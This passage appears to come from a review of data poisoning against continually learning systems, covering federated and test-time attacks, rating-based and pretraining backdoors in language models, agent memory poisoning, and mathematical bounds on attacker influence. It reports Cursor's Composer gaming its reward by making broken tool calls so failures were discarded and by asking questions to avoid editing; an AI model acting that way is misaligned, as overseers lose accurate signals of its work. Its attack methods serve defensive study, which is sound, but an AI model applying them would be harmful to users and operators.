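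In the best-known result, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, after 1,000 preparatory updates. This was in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send proposed weight changes to a server that combines them. The attacker altered the proposed changes directly, which is far more powerful than altering images.

When the attacker could alter only the images fed to an online learner, the largest single-step drop in accuracy was about 12 points, from 78.5% to 66.1%. A poisoned final batch without the preparation lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so the preparation still multiplied the damage. When the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, the drop was about 6 points.

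All these versions assume that the attacker sees the model's state throughout and knows the final batch in advance. Few outsiders could know this much about a model on a server, but someone who controls a device that receives every new version of the model comes closer. A tight cap on the size of each update prevented most of the damage in the federated simulation, leaving accuracy at 81%, but it also slowed ordinary learning.

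### Poisoning a model while it makes predictions

In test-time adaptation, the model trains on every query, so an attacker can poison it without access to a training set. Su and colleagues describe two attacks from 2023 that made test-time adaptation methods look extremely vulnerable. The first, DIA, uses the live model's weights and other users' images in the same batch to design inputs that make the model misclassify those images. The second, TePA, uses a substitute model and feeds in all its poisoned data before adaptation begins.

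Su and colleagues considered both attacks unrealistic. DIA requires more access than an ordinary customer has, and TePA's attacker would have to take over the service before anyone else uses it. Sending the same image repeatedly to see how the model reacts might also trigger an alert. They add that DIA can succeed by disturbing the averages computed over the current batch, without causing any lasting change to the model.

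The more realistic attacker starts with a public copy of the original model and updates it using the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker then designs images that produce harmful updates but whose internal features resemble those of normal images, because otherwise the harm tends not to affect other users. One version of the attack makes the model spread its probability across the wrong answers, which produces large updates. Another makes the model confidently wrong, which gets past filters that reject uncertain predictions.

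The table gives the percentage of other users' images that the model misclassified, with the attacker's queries spread evenly through the stream. Tent is a basic method that makes the model's predictions more confident, and CoTTA also averages the model's weights over time. The test images are corrupted versions of images from standard collections.

| Test images | No adaptation | Tent, no attack | Tent, first version of the attack | CoTTA, no attack | CoTTA, first version of the attack |
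|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.8 | 19.7 | 73.9 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2 | 60.3 | 92.1 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| ImageNet | 82.1 | 63.5 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack made Tent much worse than a model that never adapts, while CoTTA lost only about one point. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the risk, particularly for newer methods. That seems right for CoTTA, but it offers little reassurance to someone who runs Tent. When restricted to realistic access, DIA raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10 to only 26.0%, while TePA, the more realistic attack, raised it to 33.8%.

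The CIFAR-100 row shows that adaptation can fail without any attacker. Tent raised the error from 46.2% to 60.3% on unpoisoned images, probably because it kept reinforcing its own mistakes. But on ImageNet, even the attacked Tent model did slightly better than one that never adapted. An operator therefore has to compare the attacked system both with a model that never adapts and with the same system when it is not under attack.

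*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of attack to devices that share what they learn. Each device adapts a common model to its own unlabelled data and sends the change to a server, which averages the changes and distributes the result. The attacker controls one device and sees only that device's data and the models the server sends out. The attacker uses the shared model's changes in past rounds to estimate what the other devices will contribute, then designs poisoned inputs based on that estimate.

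Averaging dilutes the attack. If 20 devices with equal amounts of data take part in a round, the attacker's update has a weight of one twentieth, and the server may not select the attacker's device in every round. But every device receives the averaged model, so honest devices start adapting from a slightly damaged model. Iftee and colleagues report that compromised devices can substantially reduce performance across the system. Keeping users' data separate is therefore not enough if their model updates are pooled.

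### How much access each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the model | Data the attacker needs | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (Pawlak and colleagues) | None | One task's data | Nearly every image in the task, or in half its classes |
| Label flipping (Liu and Ditzler) | None | Examples of the old task | Adds mislabelled examples, 1–5% of the training data |
| PACOL (Liu and Ditzler) | Weights, or a substitute model | The new task's data and examples like the old task's | Pixels, in 1–5% of the training data |
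| Forgetting one task (Han and colleagues) | Current weights | Every task's data | Pixels in the new task |
| BrainWash (Abbasi and colleagues) | Current weights | The new task's data | Pixels in the new task |
| Poisoned replay (Kang and colleagues) | Substitute classifier and generator | The current task's data | Pixels and some labels, in 10–40% of images |
| Accumulative poisoning (Pang and colleagues) | Live weights at every step | Incoming batches, including the final one | Pixels in 10–100% of each batch, or updates sent by devices |
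| Test-time poisoning (Su and colleagues) | Original weights and answers to the attacker's own queries | The attacker's own images | Pixels in the attacker's own queries |
| Federated test-time poisoning (Iftee and colleagues) | Each shared model the server sends out | One device's data | Inputs on that device |

An attacker who knows less usually has to change more of the data. Blur requires no knowledge but has to cover almost a whole task, while PACOL changes 5% of the data or less but needs a model to calculate the changes. Label flipping is an exception, since it requires neither a model nor much data, but its examples are easier to filter out. Substitute models worked well enough in several of these experiments that an operator shouldn't rely on secret weights for protection. Controlling who can fill a batch seems more useful, because it also limits accidents.

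The accuracy figures don't show which attacks are more dangerous, because the experiments measure accuracy differently. One reports average accuracy over all tasks, another reports accuracy on a single target, and a third reports how far accuracy has dropped since the network first learned each task. The experiments also use different networks, datasets and amounts of poison.

### What small image benchmarks leave unknown

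Most of these experiments use small images and small networks trained on between five and twenty tasks. Pawlak and colleagues' undamaged network scored 48.8%, which is probably too low for most products. A stronger model might have more reliable features and suffer less, or it might lose more because it starts with a higher score. The results on elastic weight consolidation show how a low starting score can hide damage.

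The way benchmarks divide up the data probably matters more than the size of the pictures. In most benchmarks, each task contains only new classes and old ones never return, which makes forgetting severe. A delivery drone, by contrast, will photograph roads again tomorrow, so later clean data may repair some of the harm. But a faulty camera may also contaminate every batch for months. Pawlak and colleagues corrupt only one batch, and few of these experiments follow a model long enough to compare repair with repeated damage.

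The results also apply best to systems that can't keep old data, such as small devices or services bound by privacy rules. When Pawlak and colleagues let the network keep 2,000 clean images, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. A company that retrains on all its data is closer to their joint training experiment, where blurring one task's images ruined performance on that task's classes and didn't affect the others.

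The experiments also don't show how often an attacker could carry out these attacks in practice. The attacker has the required access from the start, and many of the experiments rely on the assumption that nobody looks closely at the data. A person glancing at the images might notice the heavy noise used in some BrainWash tests, but nobody would look at images that go straight from a sensor into training.

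An engineer shouldn't use these percentages as a forecast for another system, but can easily repeat the blur experiment on a copy of their own model, because it requires no skill in designing attacks. The engineer corrupts one recent batch in the way a real sensor might fail, runs the normal update, and tests the copy on clean examples of old and new conditions. The test should continue through several later updates, because poisoned replay and false cues can do harm that doesn't appear after the first.

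## Language models and agents that learn from their users

A deployed language model can learn from its users in two ways. The developer can update the model's weights using users' ratings of its answers or signs of whether they found the answers useful. Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the system keeps written notes and reads them in later sessions. Systems that keep notes are often agents, meaning that the model can take actions such as running programs or sending emails.

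Language models now commonly keep notes between conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can remember details about a user, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can keep a memory in files. Companies publish less about how they train models on live use. The most detailed account comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool.

### Training on live use at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits users' code. RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely if it earns a high score, called a reward. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become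 significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so several new versions can come out in one day. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code, Cursor said it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

The gains were modest. In a comparison on live users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

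The training also went wrong twice without any attacker. In one case, Cursor originally discarded every example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, such as a tool for reading files. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results. If a model's own behaviour determines which examples a training-data filter discards, training can teach the model to get its failures discarded.

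In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of sessions with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in simulation, because real users want working code and react badly when they don't get it. That is plausible for honest users, but a hostile user can deliberately react well to bad code.

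### What one user's votes can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm such a user could do using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 post about sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in GPT-4o as an example of a company updating its models with user feedback.

An attacker who can vote on a model's answers but not write them can still teach it something new. The attacker words a prompt so that the model sometimes gives its normal answer and sometimes a false one, then upvotes the false one. After training, the model also tends to prefer the false answer when someone asks the question plainly.

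Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single votes. Its loss for one vote is

$$\ell = 1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r - z\,]\big), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The fraction divides the probability the model now gives that answer by the probability a frozen copy from before training gives it, so $r$ rises as the answer becomes more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts, and $z$ measures how far the model has moved overall. Training on an upvote therefore raises the answer's probability. Like the online learner's update rule, the loss has no term for who supplied the example or whether it is true.

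Hillel and colleagues used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B, and report their main results for Zephyr. The training set had 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. One set of poisoned ratings promoted an invented animal. After the attack, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a similar test before release would not have caught the attack.

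The false facts rarely appeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000, it reverted to what it had learned before. False content reached 16% of open answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Placing the poisoned examples directly in the training data, without first getting the model to generate them, made 93% of open answers false. Strict control over who can write to the training set therefore still matters, even if anyone can submit ratings.

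Getting the model to write insecure code was easier. With the same 200 ratings, it switched off the check on a website's security certificate in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model already knew how to write such code and only had to prefer it, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it knew. If so, operators should worry most about bad habits the model is already capable of, and should test for them before each release.

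The attack's success also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but the effect looks much weaker.

A company's training process would differ from this experiment in several ways. The researchers created the attacker's ratings themselves, mixed them with ordinary ratings from a public dataset, and trained on everything, without filtering the ratings or capping how many one user could contribute. They also trained only a small set of added weights. The attacker's share was also large, at 10%, which would be 100,000 ratings out of a million. In the most diluted test they describe, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, still led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time. This doesn't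 show whether 100 ratings would have any effect among a million.

### Why a small percentage is not reassuring

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) gives a reason not to rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data. The study, by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

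With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A safety guarantee stated as a share of the data, like those in the next section, therefore allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows.

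Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour to plant, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors. But Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a more serious backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, and planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning is closer than pretraining to how a company updates a model on its users' data, but the attacker in these experiments could still write whole examples, which a voter can't do.

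Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered most. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the weights in the same direction, and that honest ratings don't cancel this effect because most are about other topics and push in unrelated directions. Honest ratings on the same topic might cancel it, but few people rate answers about an obscure animal.

### Caps and delays

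If an attack's success depends on the number of malicious ratings, an operator should limit how many ratings each person can contribute, and not count on honest users to outvote an attacker. A cap of ten ratings per account in each update would still let one account supply 200 ratings over 20 updates, which takes about four days at Cursor's pace. Spreading the ratings out might not weaken the attack either. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell in the same batch, possibly because the model learns the behaviour over several separate steps. A cap over several months is safer, but an attacker can still open more accounts, as Microsoft alleged in the Hotmail case.

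An operator can also hold ratings for a week or two before training on them. This gives staff time to notice that a group of new accounts has been voting on the same odd topic, and to remove ratings from accounts that they later ban. But the delay only helps if somebody checks the ratings during that time, and it conflicts with the way Cursor trains. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the version they are currently training, because feedback on older versions makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A delay therefore suits a company that retrains every few months much better than one that updates every five hours. Hillel and colleagues did not test either measure, so how much protection they give is still a guess.

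### Notes that outlast the conversation

An agent with memory can be poisoned without any training. The software saves pieces of text during one session, then finds relevant pieces in a later session and adds them to the model's input, where the model may treat them as established fact. Promptfoo, summarising *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, lists four ways in which text gets into memory. A user can ask the agent to remember something, the agent can follow standing instructions to save certain things, the software can condense a long conversation into a summary, and the agent can turn past experience into a reusable procedure. An inventory of routes into memory should include all four, because only the first involves a deliberate request from the user.

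The bad text can come from someone who never uses the agent. *Hidden in Memory*, a 2026 conference paper, describes documents, web pages and code repositories that cause an assistant to save a false memory about its user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. When a later session retrieved it, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of cases. The whole attack succeeded less often, because some sessions never retrieved the memory, and its success rate varied greatly with the model and the memory software. The security team Unit 42 used the same route in a demonstration described in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), where hidden instructions altered the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock and so carried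 over into later sessions.

An ordinary user can also poison an agent's memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, planted harmful records just by sending the agent queries and reading its replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a private memory mostly limits the damage to one person, while a shared one can mislead many agents at once. Giving each user a separate memory is thus a simple and strong protection, but it stops agents from learning from one another's work.

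These are laboratory results. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that one expert thinks attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely.

### Why checks of single steps miss slow changes

A 2026 study by a researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined how attacks on memory develop over time. It covered 2,614 simulated attack sequences of four types, which the researchers call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers explains in an article republished by Stuff that slow-drift and backdoor attacks could get past checks that looked at each step separately, because the attacks' effects appeared only in later interactions.

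Slow drift can get past a check that only limits the size of each change. Suppose an agent that handles refunds keeps a note of the largest refund it may approve without asking, which starts at $50, and a check rejects any change of more than 10%. An attacker who gets the agent to raise the limit by 10% twenty times passes the check each time and brings the limit to about $336. Comparing each new value with the original $50 would stop the attack at the second step. A tester looking for a backdoor has to continue the session, or start new ones, to see what the agent does with its notes.

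The researchers also found that some attacks looked less worrying at one stage than at the stage before, and then took effect. A reviewer who sees an agent's behaviour return to normal should therefore read its memory before closing the case. Because the researchers constructed the attacks, the study can't show how often they happen in practice, as iXBT notes.

Checking notes as the agent saves them has a similar weakness. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) found that such checks accept notes that look harmless but do damage later, when the agent retrieves several of them together or meets a trigger. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) tested six other defences on nine open models in 5,040 runs, using attacks that waited for a later trigger. Four of the six let through about as many attacks as no defence.

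One alternative is to check memories when the agent uses them. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in behaviour. In its example, one memory looks suspicious, but the harmful one is an ordinary-looking note containing an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the ordinary-looking note stops the harmful payment, so a filter that judged notes by their wording would have picked the wrong one.

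### Undoing a bad memory and a bad update

A bad memory is easier to undo than a bad weight update, provided the operator can find it. Memories are text, so a person can read them and delete one without losing the rest. But deleting a false memory may not remove the false claim, because an agent that acted on it may have saved a record of what it did that repeats the claim. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, measures separately how long the original poisoned memories survive and how often the poison spreads into new or rewritten ones.

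TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a proposal to store every memory with its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. To allow selective cleanup, each record must also list the earlier memories the agent read when it wrote the new one. An operator who finds a poisoned web page can then remove every memory derived from it. Without those links, a summary of the page looks like the agent's own work, and the safest remedy is to restore the agent's entire memory to its state before it read the page.

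A rating leaves no separate entry in the model's weights, so deleting bad ratings from the log doesn't repair the model. Further training on clean data helps only slowly. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor faded gradually, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed with clean data. The dependable remedy is again rollback. If the model is updated every five hours, undoing an attack that went unnoticed for two weeks means going back about 67 versions. The operator could then retrain on the clean ratings from those two weeks, but many would be ratings of the poisoned versions' answers, the kind of outdated feedback Cursor tries to avoid.

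Neither remedy reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment. If the developer trains on users' conversations, answers based on a false memory may already have changed the model's weights by the time the memory is deleted.

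## Calculating how far an attacker can move the model

The experiments described so far measure the damage that particular attacks did to particular models, and a cleverer attack might do more. A mathematical bound applies to every attack that fits its assumptions. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives a four-step method for finding such a bound. The analyst specifies how the system learns and what the attacker knows and wants, states the attacker's limits, works out the best attack within those limits, and calculates how much that attack achieves. The paper applies the method to a learner simple enough for a reader to follow every step by hand.

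### A detector that learns from whatever it accepts

The learner is an anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike its past data. It keeps a running average of that data and accepts any new point within a fixed distance $r$ of the average. Each accepted point updates the average, and the detector discards the rest. The acceptance rule is a simple distribution boundary that moves whenever the detector learns. Engineers have used detectors like this to spot intrusions on computer networks and to monitor vibration in jet engines.

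Suppose the detector monitors the size of requests to a website. The average is 500 bytes and $r$ is 100, so the detector accepts requests from 400 to 600 bytes. An attacker wants it to accept a harmful request of 900 bytes. The attacker can send extra requests but can't change or delete anyone else's. The example also assumes that the attacker always knows the current average, which is somewhat realistic because someone who can observe the same traffic can estimate it.

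Sending the 900-byte request now would achieve nothing, since the detector would discard it. The best choice is a request of 600 bytes, right on the edge of the accepted region. To see why, write the attacker's point as $c + b$, where $c$ is the current average and $b$ is the step away from it. The detector accepts the point only if $b$ is no longer than $r$, and then moves the average by some fraction of $b$. The average therefore moves furthest towards the target when $b$ points straight at the target and is as long as the rule allows. If $a$ is an arrow of length one in that direction, the best attack point at step $i$ is

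$$x_i = c_i + r\,a$$

The accepted region then shifts slightly, so the next point can lie slightly further out and still pass the check. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement $D$, the distance in radii that the average has moved towards the target. To get the 900-byte request accepted, the attacker has to move the average to 800, a displacement of three.

### Remembering everything, or forgetting

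Assume for now that the attacker supplies every new point. If the detector started with $n$ points and remembers everything, the $k$-th attack point is one of $n + k$ and moves the average by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ attack points, the displacement is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. It follows that the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points for a shift of $D$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of three radii takes about 19,100 points. Each further radius takes 2.7 times as many points as the one before, so the first takes about 1,700 and the third about 12,700.

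A detector with a fixed window always gives its memory a weight of $n$ points. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one point's worth of the current average. Every attack point then moves the average by $r/n$, however long the attack has lasted, so

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

The same shift of three radii now takes only 3,000 points.

Remembering everything is safer but defeats the purpose of continual learning. The formulas apply to honest and malicious data alike, so they also limit how fast the detector can follow an honest change. If customers' requests really grew to 800 bytes, a detector that remembered a million old requests would need at least 19 million new ones to catch up. Forgetting old data helps a system adapt but also makes it easier to attack. Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger window as a compromise. A window of 10,000 points raises the number of points an attacker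 needs to 30,000, but it slows the response to real drift by the same factor.

The displacement also depends on which point the model forgets. Dropping a random point gives an average displacement of $i/n$. Dropping the oldest point, as a sliding window does, is worse for the defender because each attack point at the leading edge replaces a point from far behind. By the same arithmetic, about 1,700 attack points are then enough to move the model three radii.

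In simulations with 100 stored points, the displacement grew linearly when the system dropped the stored point most similar to each new one, even though this rule keeps the memory varied. The rule was about as secure as remembering everything when each point had only two measurements, but less secure than the simplest window when each had 100.

### When normal data pulls the average back

An attacker rarely supplies the whole stream. Suppose each arriving point has a probability $v$ of being the attacker's and is otherwise normal. An attack point pushes the average forward by $1/n$ of a radius. A normal point pulls it back towards the start by $1/n$ of the distance it has moved. The expected displacement therefore changes as follows, with $i$ now counting all arriving points:

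$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}] = \mathbb{E}[D_i] + \frac{v}{n} - \frac{1-v}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[D_i]$$

The pull gets stronger as the average moves away, until it cancels the push. At that point $v = (1-v)D$, so the expected displacement approaches

$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the stream can move the average by at most about 0.05 radii, or 5 bytes in the example, no matter how long the attack lasts. With a window of 1,000 points, the attacker gets 94% of the way to that limit after 3,000 arrivals. Moving the average by one radius requires control of 50% of the stream, and moving it by three requires 75%.

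This is a much stronger guarantee than making each point take the attacker a lot of effort, but it depends on several assumptions. The first is that the average of the normal data never changes, so there is no drift. If normal requests are growing, that growth helps the attacker move the model in the same direction.

The second assumption is that the attacker's points arrive at random among the normal ones. Suppose an attacker sends 5% of the 60,000 requests a site receives in a month. Those 3,000 requests can move a window of 1,000 points by three radii if they all arrive in a row on a quiet night. An operator who relies on this bound has to limit the attacker's share of every window, not just of the month's requests.

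The third assumption is that the detector accepts every normal point, however far the average has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this a simplification and later drop it. In the example, a shift of one radius moves the accepted region to between 500 and 700 bytes, so the detector rejects any normal request below 500. Rejected requests no longer pull the average back, so the attacker can move it faster. The limit of one radius for a 50% attacker is therefore unreliable unless something else stops the average from moving further.

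Their remedy is an alarm. If the detector starts rejecting more than a share $\alpha$ of normal points, the operator restores a safe earlier version. With this rule, and normal data spread evenly on both sides of the average, the expected displacement is at most

$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 5% attacker and an alarm at 0.5%, that comes to 0.058 radii, slightly more than the simpler formula's 0.053. But the alarm needs an accurate measurement of $\alpha$. A rejected request might be normal or part of an attack, so the operator needs a trusted reference set to test the detector on. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only once there is enough to estimate the rate.

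### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov checked the formulas on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute and on attacks based on 20 real exploits, which are inputs that take advantage of software flaws. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The exploits lay close to the normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region.

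The table applies the formulas to these two exploits and to larger shifts, for a detector with 1,000 points. The middle columns assume the attacker supplies every new point. The last column gives the share of new points the attacker must supply when normal data keeps arriving.

| Shift needed, in radii | Points, if the detector remembers everything | Points, with a fixed window | Share of the stream needed |
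|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 (nearest exploit) | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.179 (farthest exploit) | 196 | 179 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 | 75% |

Keeping all past data gives almost no extra protection against the real exploits, because the curve flattens only after the attacker has added a lot of data. An engineer should therefore measure how far the most harmful inputs lie from the boundary before choosing a window.

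In the experiment with full control, the detector held 250 points, and each new point replaced the most similar existing one. The attacker needed between 5 and 88 requests, equivalent to overwriting 2 to 35% of the points. The attack progressed about half as fast as the simplest formula predicts, partly because the attacker had to build valid requests and couldn't always hit the ideal point.

The predictions for limited control were accurate. For the farthest exploit, the predicted threshold was 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, the predicted threshold was 5.5%, and the attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. But these simulations drew normal requests at random from a fixed pool, so they do not test what happens when normal traffic drifts.

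Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5.5% of the traffic on a highly visible site would probably be too expensive for an attacker. That seems optimistic for all but the largest sites. On a site with a million requests a day, 5.5% is 55,000 requests, or less than one a second. The bound is more useful to an operator who also limits how many requests each source can contribute to training.

### Attackers who watch and react

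A static attacker corrupts part of a dataset before training begins and can't change anything afterwards. A reactive attacker watches the model as it learns and chooses each bad example accordingly. The attacker in the detector example is reactive, because the best point depends on the current average. A static attacker would have to guess where the average will be, and the detector would discard any point placed too far ahead of the actual average.

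*Adaptive* often describes a reactive attacker, but *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) uses it for one who sees the examples drawn for the learner and alters them before the learner gets them. The paper's "oblivious" attacker can change the source of the data but not the individual examples.

The formula for the detector covers a reactive attacker, but only for that detector. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give a more general method. Their learner can use any rule that turns the current model $\theta$ and one new example into the next model $\theta'$. Each example is the attacker's with probability $\epsilon$, and the attacker has to choose it from a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$, such as all inputs below a certain size. The attacker may know the full history of the model and wants to make its average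 loss over the long run as high as possible. The method produces a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on that average:

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\; z \in \mathcal{A}} \Big( \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss of the current model, $z$ is the attacker's example, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whether the next example is the attacker's or a normal one. The analyst can choose any function $\lambda$ that gives every possible model a score.

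The formula works because rises and falls in the score cancel out over a long run. The average of the expression in the large brackets therefore equals the average loss, so the average loss can't exceed the expression's largest value. Any choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful. A good $\lambda$ gives damaged models high scores, so that the fall in score as normal data repairs a model offsets its high current loss.

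### The certificate for an average

For a learner that estimates an average, Bose and colleagues measure loss as the squared distance from the true average. They assume that normal data follows a bell curve and that the attacker's examples lie within a fixed distance of the true average. If $\lambda$ is a quadratic function, finding the lowest limit becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably. The software calculates this limit for a given learning rate, attacker's share and spread of the data, as there is no general formula as short as $v/(1-v)$.

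For an average of single numbers, though, the theorem gives a limit that anyone can work out by hand. Let $\mu$ be the true average, $R$ the largest distance the attacker may use, $s$ the standard deviation of normal data, and $\eta$ the learning rate, so that each new example $z$ moves the estimate by $\eta(z - \theta)$. Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = (\theta - \mu)^2/\eta$ gives

$$\text{average squared error} \;\le\; \epsilon^2 R^2 (1-\eta) + \eta\big(\epsilon R^2 + (1-\epsilon)s^2\big)$$

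The first part of the limit comes from the attacker's steady push, and the second comes from random variation between individual examples, which matters less as the learning rate falls. In the web example, suppose the attacker sends 5% of requests, all within 100 bytes of the true average, and normal requests have a standard deviation of 40 bytes. With a learning rate of 0.001, which corresponds to a window of 1,000 points, the limit is about 27 bytes squared, or a typical error of about 5 bytes.

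That is almost the same as for the detector with the moving boundary, but the difference grows with the attacker's share of the stream. With a low learning rate, an attacker who controls half the stream can push the average by about 50 bytes when the permitted region is fixed, compared with 100 under the formula for a moving one. An attacker who controls the entire stream can push it by at most 100 bytes with a fixed region and without limit with a moving one. The fixed region protects the model better because it stays in place when the attacker shifts the average. However, it is centred on the true average, which the learner is meant to estimate. An operator would have to place the region using trusted data and move it deliberately when conditions really change.

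The certificate limits only the average loss over a long period, so the loss can still be much higher for short periods. In a medical device, an hour of high loss may matter more than a low average over the year.

As a defence, Bose and colleagues also add tuned random noise to each update, and they report lower errors in tests. Their own formula doesn't justify this for an average, because noise only makes the result worse there.

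### Which models the certificates cover

The theorem applies to any update rule, but calculating the limit requires searching over every possible model and every permitted example. Bose and colleagues do this for averages and for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They leave deep networks to future work.

Tests of the linear version used pairs of image classes, such as handwritten ones and sevens, with 1 to 5% of the training data poisoned. Three kinds of attack all caused less loss than the certified upper bound. The true worst case lies between the strongest attack tried and that bound, but the tests can't show where. Using the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights also showed that poor choices left a model much more vulnerable to poisoning.

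Another test used human ratings of how helpful and correct chatbot answers were, which is close to how companies learn from users. But it trained only a linear model, using numbers that a fixed language model produced from each answer. The guarantee doesn't cover a company that also trains the language model on those ratings.

The calculation also needs the distribution of the normal data, which an operator seldom knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore tune the learner on similar datasets and hope the settings carry over. Those settings may well be sensible, but a certificate calculated for earlier data no longer applies once the distribution changes.

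### Why a small share can be enough in a large network

An attacker who supplies 5% of the detector's data can barely move its average, because every normal point pulls the average back. In a classifier, though, a normal example corrects only the weights that its own inputs use, so a month of daytime data could not repair the night-time weight in the earlier example.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can exploit this gap. The attacker picks a combination of input features that clean data barely uses, such as pixels that are always black. Training on one example with this pattern and the attacker's label changes the weights for those features, and training on clean data barely changes them back. Adding the same pattern to any later input then triggers the backdoor.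 If clean data never uses those features, the best linear classifier with the poisoned example behaves identically on clean data to the best one without it, so an accuracy test on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor.

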